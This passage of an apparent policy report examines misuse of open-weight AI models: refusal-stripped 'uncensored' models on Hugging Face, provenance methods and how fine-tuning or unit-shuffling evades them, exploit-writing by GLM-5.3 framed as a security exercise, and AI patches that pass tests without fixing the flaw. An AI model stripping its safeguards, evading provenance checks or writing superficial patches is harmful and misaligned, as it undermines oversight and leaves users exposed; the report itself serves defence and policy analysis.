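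Download counts also don't show what people use the models for. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and for generating malware. The other 75% could have legitimate or harmful purposes.

The number of new applications began rising quickly in mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to run models at home and has its own library of them. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. This suggests that convenience affects use more than the number of uncensored models does.

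### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is less clear how the policy applies to a model that has only had its refusals removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for Transformer, reported that the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" in July, and that many remained in November.

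He found one case in which Hugging Face had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks. In early October, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". The same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 and an unrestricted Kimi K3.1 Pro. A different uploader described a GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

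Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only turns a model into "an answering machine". Security researchers have legitimate uses for such a model, as Hugging Face's investigators found when closed models refused to help them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the modified models to everyone. An uploader can also easily evade a policy based on stated purpose by deleting the word "offensive" and publishing the same weights.

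Removing an uploader's account does not necessarily remove the models. One of the three largest repackagers had published 936 copies before its account disappeared from Hugging Face, and according to 10a Labs, those models still exist as further copies elsewhere. The most-copied producer's 192 original models had about 1,800 repackaged versions, so deleting the originals would leave most versions available.

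### Cloud companies, criminal markets and security firms

A cloud company that only rents out processors may see just the payment details and how long the machines ran, far less than a company that runs the model for its customers. Customers can also choose a host that advertises fewer restrictions. Venice.ai, for example, sells access to explicitly uncensored models, one of them for $0.20 per million input tokens. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that used Venice.ai's service or the uncensored model Venice.ai had commissioned.

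Developers of closed models can study misuse in more detail. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports a year-long Anthropic investigation into how attackers were using AI and matches their activities to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Nobody could produce an equivalent account of how attackers use GLM-5.3 on private machines.

Criminal marketplaces offer another partial view of misuse. ThreatDown reports that some resell access to legitimate frontier models, so criminals who use AI are not necessarily using open-weight models. Advertisements can show what buyers want and what it costs, but sellers have little reason to be honest about which model a service uses.

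Security firms see what reaches the victim, such as malicious code, stolen passwords and the commands an attacker typed. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe credits CrowdStrike with documenting the partly autonomous use of AI to write malware and the systems that control it, and Google with documenting one-off scripts written during an operation. Such findings can show that attackers use AI without showing which model they used.

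Attribution is much easier when a model's developer has records. About a week after Hugging Face disclosed its July break-in, OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. If someone had carried out the same attack with a private copy of an open-weight model, no developer could have identified its model as the cause.

An incident report that names a model should also explain what the attacker used it for and whether the attack depended on it. The model may not have made a difference. For example, the attacker might have used GLM-5.3 to write a script they could easily have copied from a website.

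### Tracing a copy to its source

Provenance methods are meant to identify which released model a copy comes from, or which model produced a piece of text. They work better when investigators have more access.

If both models' weights are available, the investigator can compare them directly. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and training starts from random numbers, so the 17th unit in one model has no reason to resemble the 17th in another. In a fine-tuned copy, however, it still resembles the 17th unit of the original. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, find the pairing of units that makes the two models look most alike, then calculate

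r = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference in position between unit i and its partner. If every unit pairs with the one in the same position, r is 1. For unrelated models it is usually close to 0. Even with only ten units, two unrelated models would line up perfectly by chance just once in 10! = 3,628,800 cases.

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same design, which form 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The method still worked on a model after 750 billion tokens of further training. Someone could evade it by shuffling the model's units, which need not change what the model does, so the researchers developed another test that first puts the units back in order. This test also worked when they retrained whole layers from scratch, but it doesn't give an exact probability of a false match.

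Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because a model trained on another model's outputs starts from its own random weights. Such comparisons could not confirm or refute the accusation that Moonshot had distilled Fable.

An investigator who can only send requests to a suspect model can still test whether it derives from a particular original, using what it remembers of the original's training data. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from earlier. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well the suspect model predicts passages from that data and checks whether its performance correlates with the order in which the original was trained on them. An unrelated model should show no such correlation.

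Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned models. In all but six cases, the chance of an unrelated model producing such a strong pattern was around 1 in 100 million or less. Three of the models that were hardest to identify had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so evading the test had reduced their quality. The main obstacle is that the investigator needs to know the order of the training data, which developers may not want to disclose. The researchers suggest that developers could reveal the order of a harmless part, such as Wikipedia articles.

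Tracing text is much harder. One version of the method needed several hundred thousand tokens to give useful results, far more than a phishing email or a social media post contains. Another needed only a few hundred, but the investigator had to retrain part of the original model several times. This second version also became unreliable after the model was fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as it was originally trained on.

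A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. Closed developers can add one as the model generates text, but anyone running an open-weight model can switch that step off. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) instead changes the model's last layer to make certain words slightly more likely, with the words varying by context. The developer keeps the unwatermarked weights secret and checks whether a text is more likely under the published weights than under the secret ones. This method detected at least 99% of watermarked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of others. It cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public.

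Fine-tuning can weaken a watermark even if nobody is trying to remove it. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested a similar approach after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. At a 1% false alarm rate, detection fell to 43% after 300 steps and 17% after 1,500, though competing methods did worse. Bakshi and colleagues report that their watermark is harder to remove by fine-tuning than earlier ones.

Fine-tuning a watermarked model can make watermark detection much less useful to an investigation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts come from a watermarked model. A detector that finds 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 99 texts correctly and 99 wrongly, so half of its matches would be right. If fine-tuning reduced detection to 17%, it would flag 17 correctly and still flag 99 wrongly, so only about 15% of its matches would be right.

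Developers can also plant a fingerprint, such as a secret phrase that makes the model give a particular reply. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that an adversary could completely bypass most existing schemes. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that needs no planted signal. The method compares two models' predicted next words on random prompts and uses unrelated models to estimate how often two models would agree by chance. But Kuditipudi and colleagues found that unrelated models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

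| Method | What the investigator needs | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Both sets of weights | Tracing copies on hosting sites |
| Training order | Access to the suspect model and the order of the original's training data | Checking what a hosted service runs |
| Watermark | Some text, and the developer's help | Screening text from lightly modified copies |
| Fingerprint | Access to the suspect model and the secret phrase | Finding copies whose users are not trying to hide |

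These methods identify the model but not the person who used it. Tracing a piece of malware to GLM-5.3 would not show which of the people who had downloaded the model had used it to make the malware.

### Sexual images of real people

Misuse is easier to document for sexual images than for hacking. The image is itself evidence of the abuse, and many people make such images with public tools whose operators can see what users request. Hugging Face offers "Spaces", demonstrations that let people run a model in the browser without installing anything. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the nonprofit AI Forensics studied the most popular Spaces and set up some of its own.

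AI Forensics found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual, and that 83% of those, or about 61% of all monitored requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the target in 95% of cases. It also reports that 6.7% targeted a minor, which would be between 4% and 7% of all requests, depending on which group the percentage refers to. It notes that fulfilling these requests would produce child sexual abuse material.

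The figures count requests, not finished images, and the most popular Spaces may not represent the whole site. These figures are still much stronger evidence of misuse than the existence of a suspicious model, because they record what people tried to do. AI Forensics also found almost no safeguards on Spaces, although Hugging Face runs the service and could require them.

Reporting models to their host can lead to removals, but not reliably. For Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, journalists sent Hugging Face the addresses of models for making sexual images of celebrities. The company removed some but left others, and did not ban the prolific uploaders the article identified.

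### Lambert's two October essays

For hacking, people have disagreed about how to interpret a lack of visible harm. On October 6, 2026, a week after Anthropic warned about GLM-5.3, Lambert argued that events were already contradicting such warnings. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for 39 days, and the Donweb blog's *GLM-5.3*, summarising his essay, noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

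Lambert treated the warnings as a prediction that events could prove wrong. By his account, the people who made them expected open-weight models to cripple computer infrastructure and cause unprecedented harm. He instead expected an increase in security incidents, which he called "an acceleration" rather than a sudden change in the level of risk.

A wave of vulnerability disclosures followed in October. By October 25, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand were asking on their podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), whether they had been wrong. Five days later, Lambert published his reconsideration after checking what the people he criticised had written and said.

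Some of the warnings had been as strong as Lambert remembered. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said in April that Mythos would cause "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Lambert thought the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had been more reasonable in predicting chaos as attackers found flaws in nearly all software. So far, Lambert wrote, this chaos had been confined to organisations running large digital products, but that could change. He kept most of his earlier view but conceded he should have given more credit to people who predicted a period of instability.

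October's most serious disclosure was of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Hackening* that researchers found them with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. A week later, he wrote in *AI #192* (2026) that security researchers had been behind most of the important hacks so far, so there had been no major damage, but he did not expect this to last. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but considers that industry a poor indicator because of its long history of hacks.

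### Why silence is weak evidence

If hackers shut down a country's power grid, people would notice the attack regardless of the software used. Lambert's observation is much weaker evidence about ordinary thefts and ransomware attacks, because these happen anyway and investigators would have to connect them to a particular model.

Suppose investigators can trace one attack in ten to the model behind it. If attackers use an open-weight model in twenty attacks, and each has the same independent chance of being traced, the probability that investigators trace none of them is

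(1 − 0.1)²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or 12%. The result depends heavily on the share of attacks that investigators can trace:

| Attacks using the model | None traced, if 1 in 100 is traceable | None traced, if 1 in 10 is traceable | None traced, if 1 in 4 is traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 24% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | Almost 0% |

If one in ten attacks is traced, finding none is good evidence that there have been fewer than a hundred, but weak evidence that there have been fewer than five. If only one in a hundred is traced, there is at least a 5% chance of finding none even after 298 attacks. Nobody has measured what share of attacks using open-weight models is traced.

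The calculation is also too optimistic for two reasons. Attackers who run a model privately and delete their files may all be hard to trace, so investigators could miss a whole group at once. Investigations also take time, so an attack in September might not appear in a public report until months later, too late for an essay written on October 6 to consider.

Researchers could run an exercise to estimate how often investigators can identify the open-weight model used in an attack. One team would attack a test network, sometimes with a known open-weight model and sometimes without, and investigators who did not know which attacks used the model would try to identify the tools. If they correctly named the model in 3 of 30 attacks that used it, that would suggest an identification rate of about 10%, although real attackers might be more careful to hide it.

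Better incident reports would also help. They should state whether investigators looked for signs of AI, what they found, and how confident they were about which model was used. Investigators should report finding nothing too, so that readers can distinguish attacks without AI from those where nobody checked. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, suggests that Congress could set up incident reporting for AI, though his concern is failures during testing at the leading companies.

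### Acting without a recall

Monitoring cannot recall a model's weights, but it can show where to make misuse harder. Hosting sites are an obvious place to start because a few accounts do much of the repackaging. 10a Labs thinks targeting repackaging would affect more of the supply than targeting the many people who remove safeguards. However, uncensored models are only a sideline for one of the three largest repackagers, which has more than 26,000 models. Banning that account would remove thousands of harmless models, so a site would do better to remove particular files and compare weights to find copies under other names.

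A site can also make dangerous models less convenient to get without deleting them. The Dolphin family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found, mainly because it is available by default in Ollama's library. Removing it from the library might discourage casual misuse, though a skilled attacker could still install the files by hand. A site could also require an identified account before a download, which would give investigators a record but leave legitimate users with somewhat less privacy.

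Cloud companies can suspend a customer, keep the relevant records and alert the police or the intended victims. They need to act quickly because the customer can move to another host. In cases involving sexual images, closing a public tool and removing the images can reduce further harm to victims even if the model remains available elsewhere.

Evidence of misuse should also change what evaluators test. If a modified version of GLM-5.3 becomes popular, evaluators can check whether it is better at hacking than the original or has merely lost its refusals. Security firms can use evidence of attackers' methods to write detection rules, and software makers can use it to decide which flaws to fix first.

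Evidence of misuse can help developers decide whether to release their next model. If investigators repeatedly find criminals using an open-weight model for the same step of an attack, its developer should test whether the successor makes that step easier and, if so, delay publishing the weights. Developers should not treat a lack of reports as grounds to publish unless investigators have shown that they would probably have noticed the misuse.

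## Preparing defences before capabilities spread

A dangerous capability that only closed models have today will probably reach attackers within months. Defenders can make it less useful to attackers by fixing software flaws, controlling access to dangerous materials and preparing to recover quickly. Resilience is the ability of people and institutions to prevent, withstand and recover from misuse of AI that is already available. Using resilience as an assurance method means showing that the necessary defences will be ready before the capability spreads. This claim covers every model, including modified copies that nobody has tested, but it requires a forecast of when the capability will spread and evidence that the defences work.

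### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Developers can filter training data to limit what a model can do, or withhold its weights to limit who can use it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect such measures to become less practical as training gets cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

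They recommend also preparing for abilities that have already spread. Someone uses an AI system in a harmful way, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider consequences. Society can intervene before each of these steps:

| Aim | AI-written emails that trick a company's staff | An AI-assisted attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the misuse | Make staff contact details harder to find | Cooperate with other countries to catch and prosecute attackers |
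| Defend against the initial harm | Train staff to recognise the emails, and limit who can open sensitive files | Use AI to find and repair flaws, and share warnings |
| Remedy the consequences | Keep some false documents on the server, so that stolen files are less useful | Give hospitals backup power, and practise restarting the grid |

Remedies require the least foresight. For example, a hospital's backup generator works whether the power failed because of a new AI model, an old one or a storm.

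Bernardi and colleagues offer this scheme to help people think of possible defences, and make no claim about which would work best. They describe a cycle for choosing among defences, in which society assesses the risks, selects responses, carries them out and measures the results. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Measuring the results matters most for assurance, because a list of planned defences does not justify confidence in any of them.

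### Adaptation buffers

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models from malicious people by tracking advanced chips, securing weights and building in safeguards. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier, but thinks trying to restrict access indefinitely would be invasive and ineffective.

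Toner's main reason is that matching any given level of ability quickly becomes cheaper. A rule for the most expensive models of the day applies to a few companies, but a rule for a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has to cover more and more people. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because soil contains traces of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly notes that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

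Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay when an ability becomes widely available, which is why she values the months when new models stay private. Researchers can also forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so defenders can start sooner. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, did something like this when they invested in protecting infrastructure before AI models were good at finding software flaws.

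Toner accepts that the buffer may still be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. In the second case, defenders would have no buffer.

### The preparation margin

The preparation margin is the lag before open-weight models match a closed model's ability, minus the time defenders need. Both periods start when the closed model first has the ability. Suppose a defender uses that model to find a software flaw in month 1, the software's maker publishes a fix in month 3, and most users have installed it by month 8. UK AISI put the lag for hacking at 4 to 7 months, so the margin is between 4 − 8 = −4 months and 7 − 8 = −1 month. Attackers would have a comparable open-weight model for one to four months before most users had the fix.

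Speeding up different parts of the process has very different effects:

| Change | Most users protected by | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 8 | −4 to −1 months |
| Find the flaw immediately | Month 7 | −3 to 0 months |
| Write the fix in one month instead of two | Month 7 | −3 to 0 months |
| Install the fix in one month instead of five | Month 4 | 0 to +3 months |

A model that is better at finding flaws saves at most a month in this example. Most of the delay comes from users who have not installed an existing fix.

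Five months may be pessimistic for a typical organisation. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. If that period began when the fix came out in month 3, half of the flaws would be patched by shortly before the end of month 6, for a margin of roughly −2 to +1 months, and the other half would take longer. Organisations have more reason to hurry with these flaws than with others, so the median for all flaws could be higher.

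The margin can also overstate how safe users are, because attackers do not always have to wait for a model that can find the flaw. A published fix shows them where to look, and turning it into an attack takes less skill than discovering the flaw. In the example, an attacker whose current model can turn the fix into an attack could start in month 3. Most users would then be exposed for up to five months, even if no open-weight model matched the original closed one until month 7.

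### Early access through Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use the lag well by giving selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview 143 days before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first several weeks. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

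Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the best public example of a partner that both found and fixed flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, it fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months.

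Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the company's results partly to better models and partly to its engineers learning to direct and combine models so that they produced more useful reports and less noise. The work involved over 100 developers, which few organisations could match.

Organisations that joined Project Glasswing later had less time to prepare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations would join once they met its security requirements. They had at most 87 days before the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which is also the median patching time in the Moody's report. An organisation patching at that pace would have needed the whole period just to install existing fixes.

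### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Outsiders can follow only part of Glasswing. Anthropic also scans open-source software and publishes the results on a dashboard. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, points out that the dashboard excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the dashboard about the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic announced in May.

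The open-source results are much less impressive than Firefox's. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the number of other flaws reported to the software's maintainers at 4,866. By this count, only about 4% of the reported flaws had a fix.

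VulnCheck used the status of each flaw in Anthropic's public ledger, which misses some repairs. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws with a released fix in the totals on its dashboard, including some whose maintainers never replied to the report. Even by Anthropic's count, seven out of eight reported flaws had no fix. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model that found these flaws, so both have an interest in how people interpret the numbers.

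An earlier reading of the dashboard shows how the backlog grew. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for May 22:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a released fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a fix | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws without a fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

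Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled, but the number still unfixed almost tripled. At three a day, maintainers would need about four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Some of these flaws are minor, and maintainers may decide not to fix all of them.

The figures from around GLM-5.3's release are the most relevant to the preparation margin. On September 8, eleven days after the model's weights came out, the ledger listed 2,736 flaws and marked 202 as fixed. If the ledger missed repairs at the same rate as in November, fewer than 600 had been fixed. The margin was already negative for most of the listed flaws.

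In May, Anthropic wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That seems hard to reconcile with the backlog, since maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. If the average covered only those 75, it left out every flaw that was taking longer. The security expert Bruce Schneier also found the low number of patches puzzling, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust results whose details it would not release. Anthropic withholds details of unfixed flaws to protect users, which is reasonable but makes the results harder to check.

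### Why fixes take so long

People have to confirm that a suspected flaw is real before anyone can repair it. By November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 suspected flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the company's bottleneck. The new service lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which speeds up reporting but gives them more work.

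The quality of the reports varies. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and the other six were of low severity. But in *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports about radare2, a tool for analysing programs, and spotting no false positives. The project's policy is to fix known flaws within 24 hours, but pancake maintains it alone, as a hobby. If each repair took only an hour, 372 repairs would take more than nine working weeks.

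Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, but delay is also risky because other people may find the same flaws in the meantime. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. If many of these are flaws that someone else reported first, attackers using similar models could find them too.

AI models can fix flaws as well as find them, but their fixes need careful checking. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested whether ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could repair six serious and complicated flaws. A repair counted as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked some ways of exploiting a flaw but not others, or wrote code that passed the tests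 without removing the underlying cause. Simpler flaws may be easier to repair, but a repair that only appears to work is dangerous because the maintainer may consider the problem solved.

Companies can patch flaws faster when they control the code. Anthropic reported that customers used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own software and did not have to wait for volunteers.

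The number of unfixed flaws is only a rough guide to danger. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, a Microsoft analysis (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), found that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of high-impact flaws. Fixing the right hundred flaws could therefore protect more people than fixing a thousand others. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Most of these flaws may be of little use to attackers, but secrecy and early repairs would also keep the number exploited low.

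### Published fixes as a guide for attackers

Even a prompt fix creates a risk if it becomes public before users receive it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly. But Firefox is open source, so anyone can examine changes to its code. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use these changes to attack the version of Firefox that people still had.

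The researchers gave the model only information available when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a visitor's files. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, in as little as 12 hours. They described the task as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked it.

The figure of about $1,000 per attack excludes the cost of learning how to carry one out. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, which included building a realistic offline environment and trying out methods. A criminal starting from scratch might have to spend more than $1,000 on the first attack, though later ones would be cheap.

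The six successes are also less independent than they seem. The attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw from a published fix with an unpublished one. The researchers reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27, so the same method might work less reliably on later versions.

Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 on them too. They caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The result still shows that two widely used browsers can differ greatly in how well they resist the same attacker.

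Both browsers now update weekly. If an attacker needs two days and a fix waits seven days for the next release, users are exposed for five days before they can install it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the main release faster, and not publishing fixes together if attackers could combine the flaws. Keeping source code secret offers limited protection, because AI models are getting better at reconstructing code from finished programs. Anthropic has shown that Mythos could do this with Windows updates.

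According to the security company Rapid7, 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). The median patching time is 87 days, which suggests that many organisations are still exposed when attacks begin.

### Biological defences

Software makers can sometimes repair a flaw in a day, while biological defences may need laboratories, factories and stockpiles. Toner suggests several biological defences, though she says she is not an expert in the field. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the adaptation buffer for this ability had already begun in 2025.

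Screening DNA orders is one defence against misuse. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. This works whichever AI model the customer used, because no model can supply the physical material. Toner cites the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI as an example.

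The share of orders that companies screen can be a misleading measure. Suppose screening covers 90% of orders and catches 95% of the dangerous ones it covers. A dangerous order placed with a randomly chosen company would have about an 86% chance of being caught (0.90 × 0.95). An attacker who knew which companies did not screen could reduce that chance to zero by ordering from one of them. A government relying on screening should therefore find out whether any supplier within an attacker's reach does not screen, and test the others with unannounced orders for harmless sequences that their systems ought to flag.

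Disease surveillance limits harm after an attack or a natural outbreak. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak 15 days earlier means responding when there are one-eighth as many cases. Useful evidence would include how long past outbreaks spread before anyone noticed them and how quickly laboratories identify unfamiliar samples in an exercise.

Defenders cannot know in advance which organism an attacker will use, so Toner favours drugs that work against many viruses, a universal flu vaccine, and infrastructure for scaling up vaccines or treatments quickly. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. If the lag in biology were the same as in hacking, which nobody has established, a defence that took eleven months to prepare would be ready four to seven months too late. Stockpiling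 masks could be much quicker and would help against many airborne diseases.

### When attackers and defenders have the same model

Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, and that Cisco has released open-weight models for finding flaws in code. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Zero-days are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix.

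A simple calculation shows why equal access need not have equal effects. Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds a share a of them, defenders find a share d, and defenders fix a share f of those they find before anyone can exploit them. If the two sides search independently, the number of usable flaws that the attacker ends up with is

N × a × (1 − f × d)

Now suppose that the program has 100 flaws and both sides use the same model, so a and d are equal:

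| Share of flaws each side finds | Left for the attacker if defenders fix everything they find | Left if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

When attackers and defenders have the same model and defenders fix every flaw they find, improvements to the model help the attacker at first and the defenders later. When defenders fix half or less of what they find, every improvement leaves the attacker with more usable flaws. Giving defenders a better model first reduces the number left. For example, if there are 100 flaws, the attacker's model finds 50% of them and defenders fix everything they find, the attacker is left with 25 usable flaws when the defenders' model also finds 50%, but only five when it finds 90%.

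In practice, attackers' and defenders' searches are unlikely to be independent, because similar models probably find many of the same flaws. This overlap helps defenders who fix flaws promptly, since the flaws an attacker finds will often have been fixed already. It does not help a maintainer with a long backlog of unfixed reports.

The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this. Mozilla was able to fix hundreds of discovered flaws within weeks, so a model available to everyone may well make Firefox safer in the long run. Among the open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard, 12% of reported flaws have a fix, so finding more flaws could mainly help attackers until repairs catch up. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall, and their results from two browsers could not settle the question.

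Anyone who claims that an open-weight model helps defenders as much as attackers should therefore identify the defenders and show that they can use the model, fix the flaws it finds and get the fixes to users.

### Where defence is slow or impossible

Some systems will not be fixed in time, however good the model that finds the flaw. A manufacturer may have gone out of business or stopped updating an old device. A hospital may be unable to switch off a machine that patients depend on, and a power company may have to wait months for planned maintenance. Owners can disconnect such systems from the internet, restrict who can reach them, or replace them. All of these options cost money, and replacement may take years.

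Anthropic recommends conventional measures for organisations that cannot rely on timely patches: secure default settings, multi-factor authentication, and detailed logs that help detect intruders. These measures can limit an attack that exploits a flaw defenders have not yet discovered.

Other harms have no equivalent of a software patch. Someone who makes a sexual image of a real person has already harmed them, and removing the image can only limit further harm. Training may help people recognise fraudulent messages, but some will still be deceived.

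Institutional change can also take much longer than the technical work. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They list a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination as reasons known defences may go unused. A software company can decide on its own to release updates faster, but a DNA screening rule needs agreement between countries if customers can order from abroad.

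### Measures a reader can check

Claims about readiness are easy to make because much of the work has yet to happen. A government, developer or industry group that relies on resilience should publish figures that outsiders can compare over time, and measure them in a way that does not flatter the result:

| Measure | What to report | What would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The share of reported flaws fixed within 30 and 90 days | An average that leaves out flaws still open |
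| Installation | Days until 50% and 90% of users have the fix | A figure for the typical user alone |
| Speed of attack | Hours that current open-weight models need to turn a published fix into an attack | Results from last year's models |
| DNA screening | Suppliers that do not screen, and the share of test orders that the others catch | The share of the market that has promised to screen |
| Disease surveillance | Days from the start of an outbreak to its detection | The number of monitoring sites |
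| Recovery | Hours needed to restore a service in a drill | A written plan that nobody has tried |

Exercises are especially useful where real attacks are rare. A hospital could disconnect a copy of its records system without warning the staff who have to restore it, then record how long they take and what they lose. A small test like this gives better evidence than a long plan, although staff may perform worse when an attack hits several hospitals at once.

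Developers should also use the figures when deciding whether to release weights. Suppose a developer argues that its model's hacking skill will be acceptable by March because 90% of users will have the relevant fixes. Before testing, it should name those fixes and say who will count the installations. If only 60% of users have installed them by March, the margin is still negative, and the developer can delay the release to give defenders more time.

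## Legal duties and the dispute over mandatory assurance

Much of the assurance work on open-weight models is voluntary. Thinking Machines chose to run a fine-tuning study, Meta decided against one, and Z.ai decided for itself that a two-week delay was enough for GLM-5.3. The European Union is the main exception. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who put a very capable model on its market without assessing the risks, whether or not they publish the weights. The United States and China have no comparable rule, and people disagree about whether they should adopt one.

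### Who is in a position to do the work

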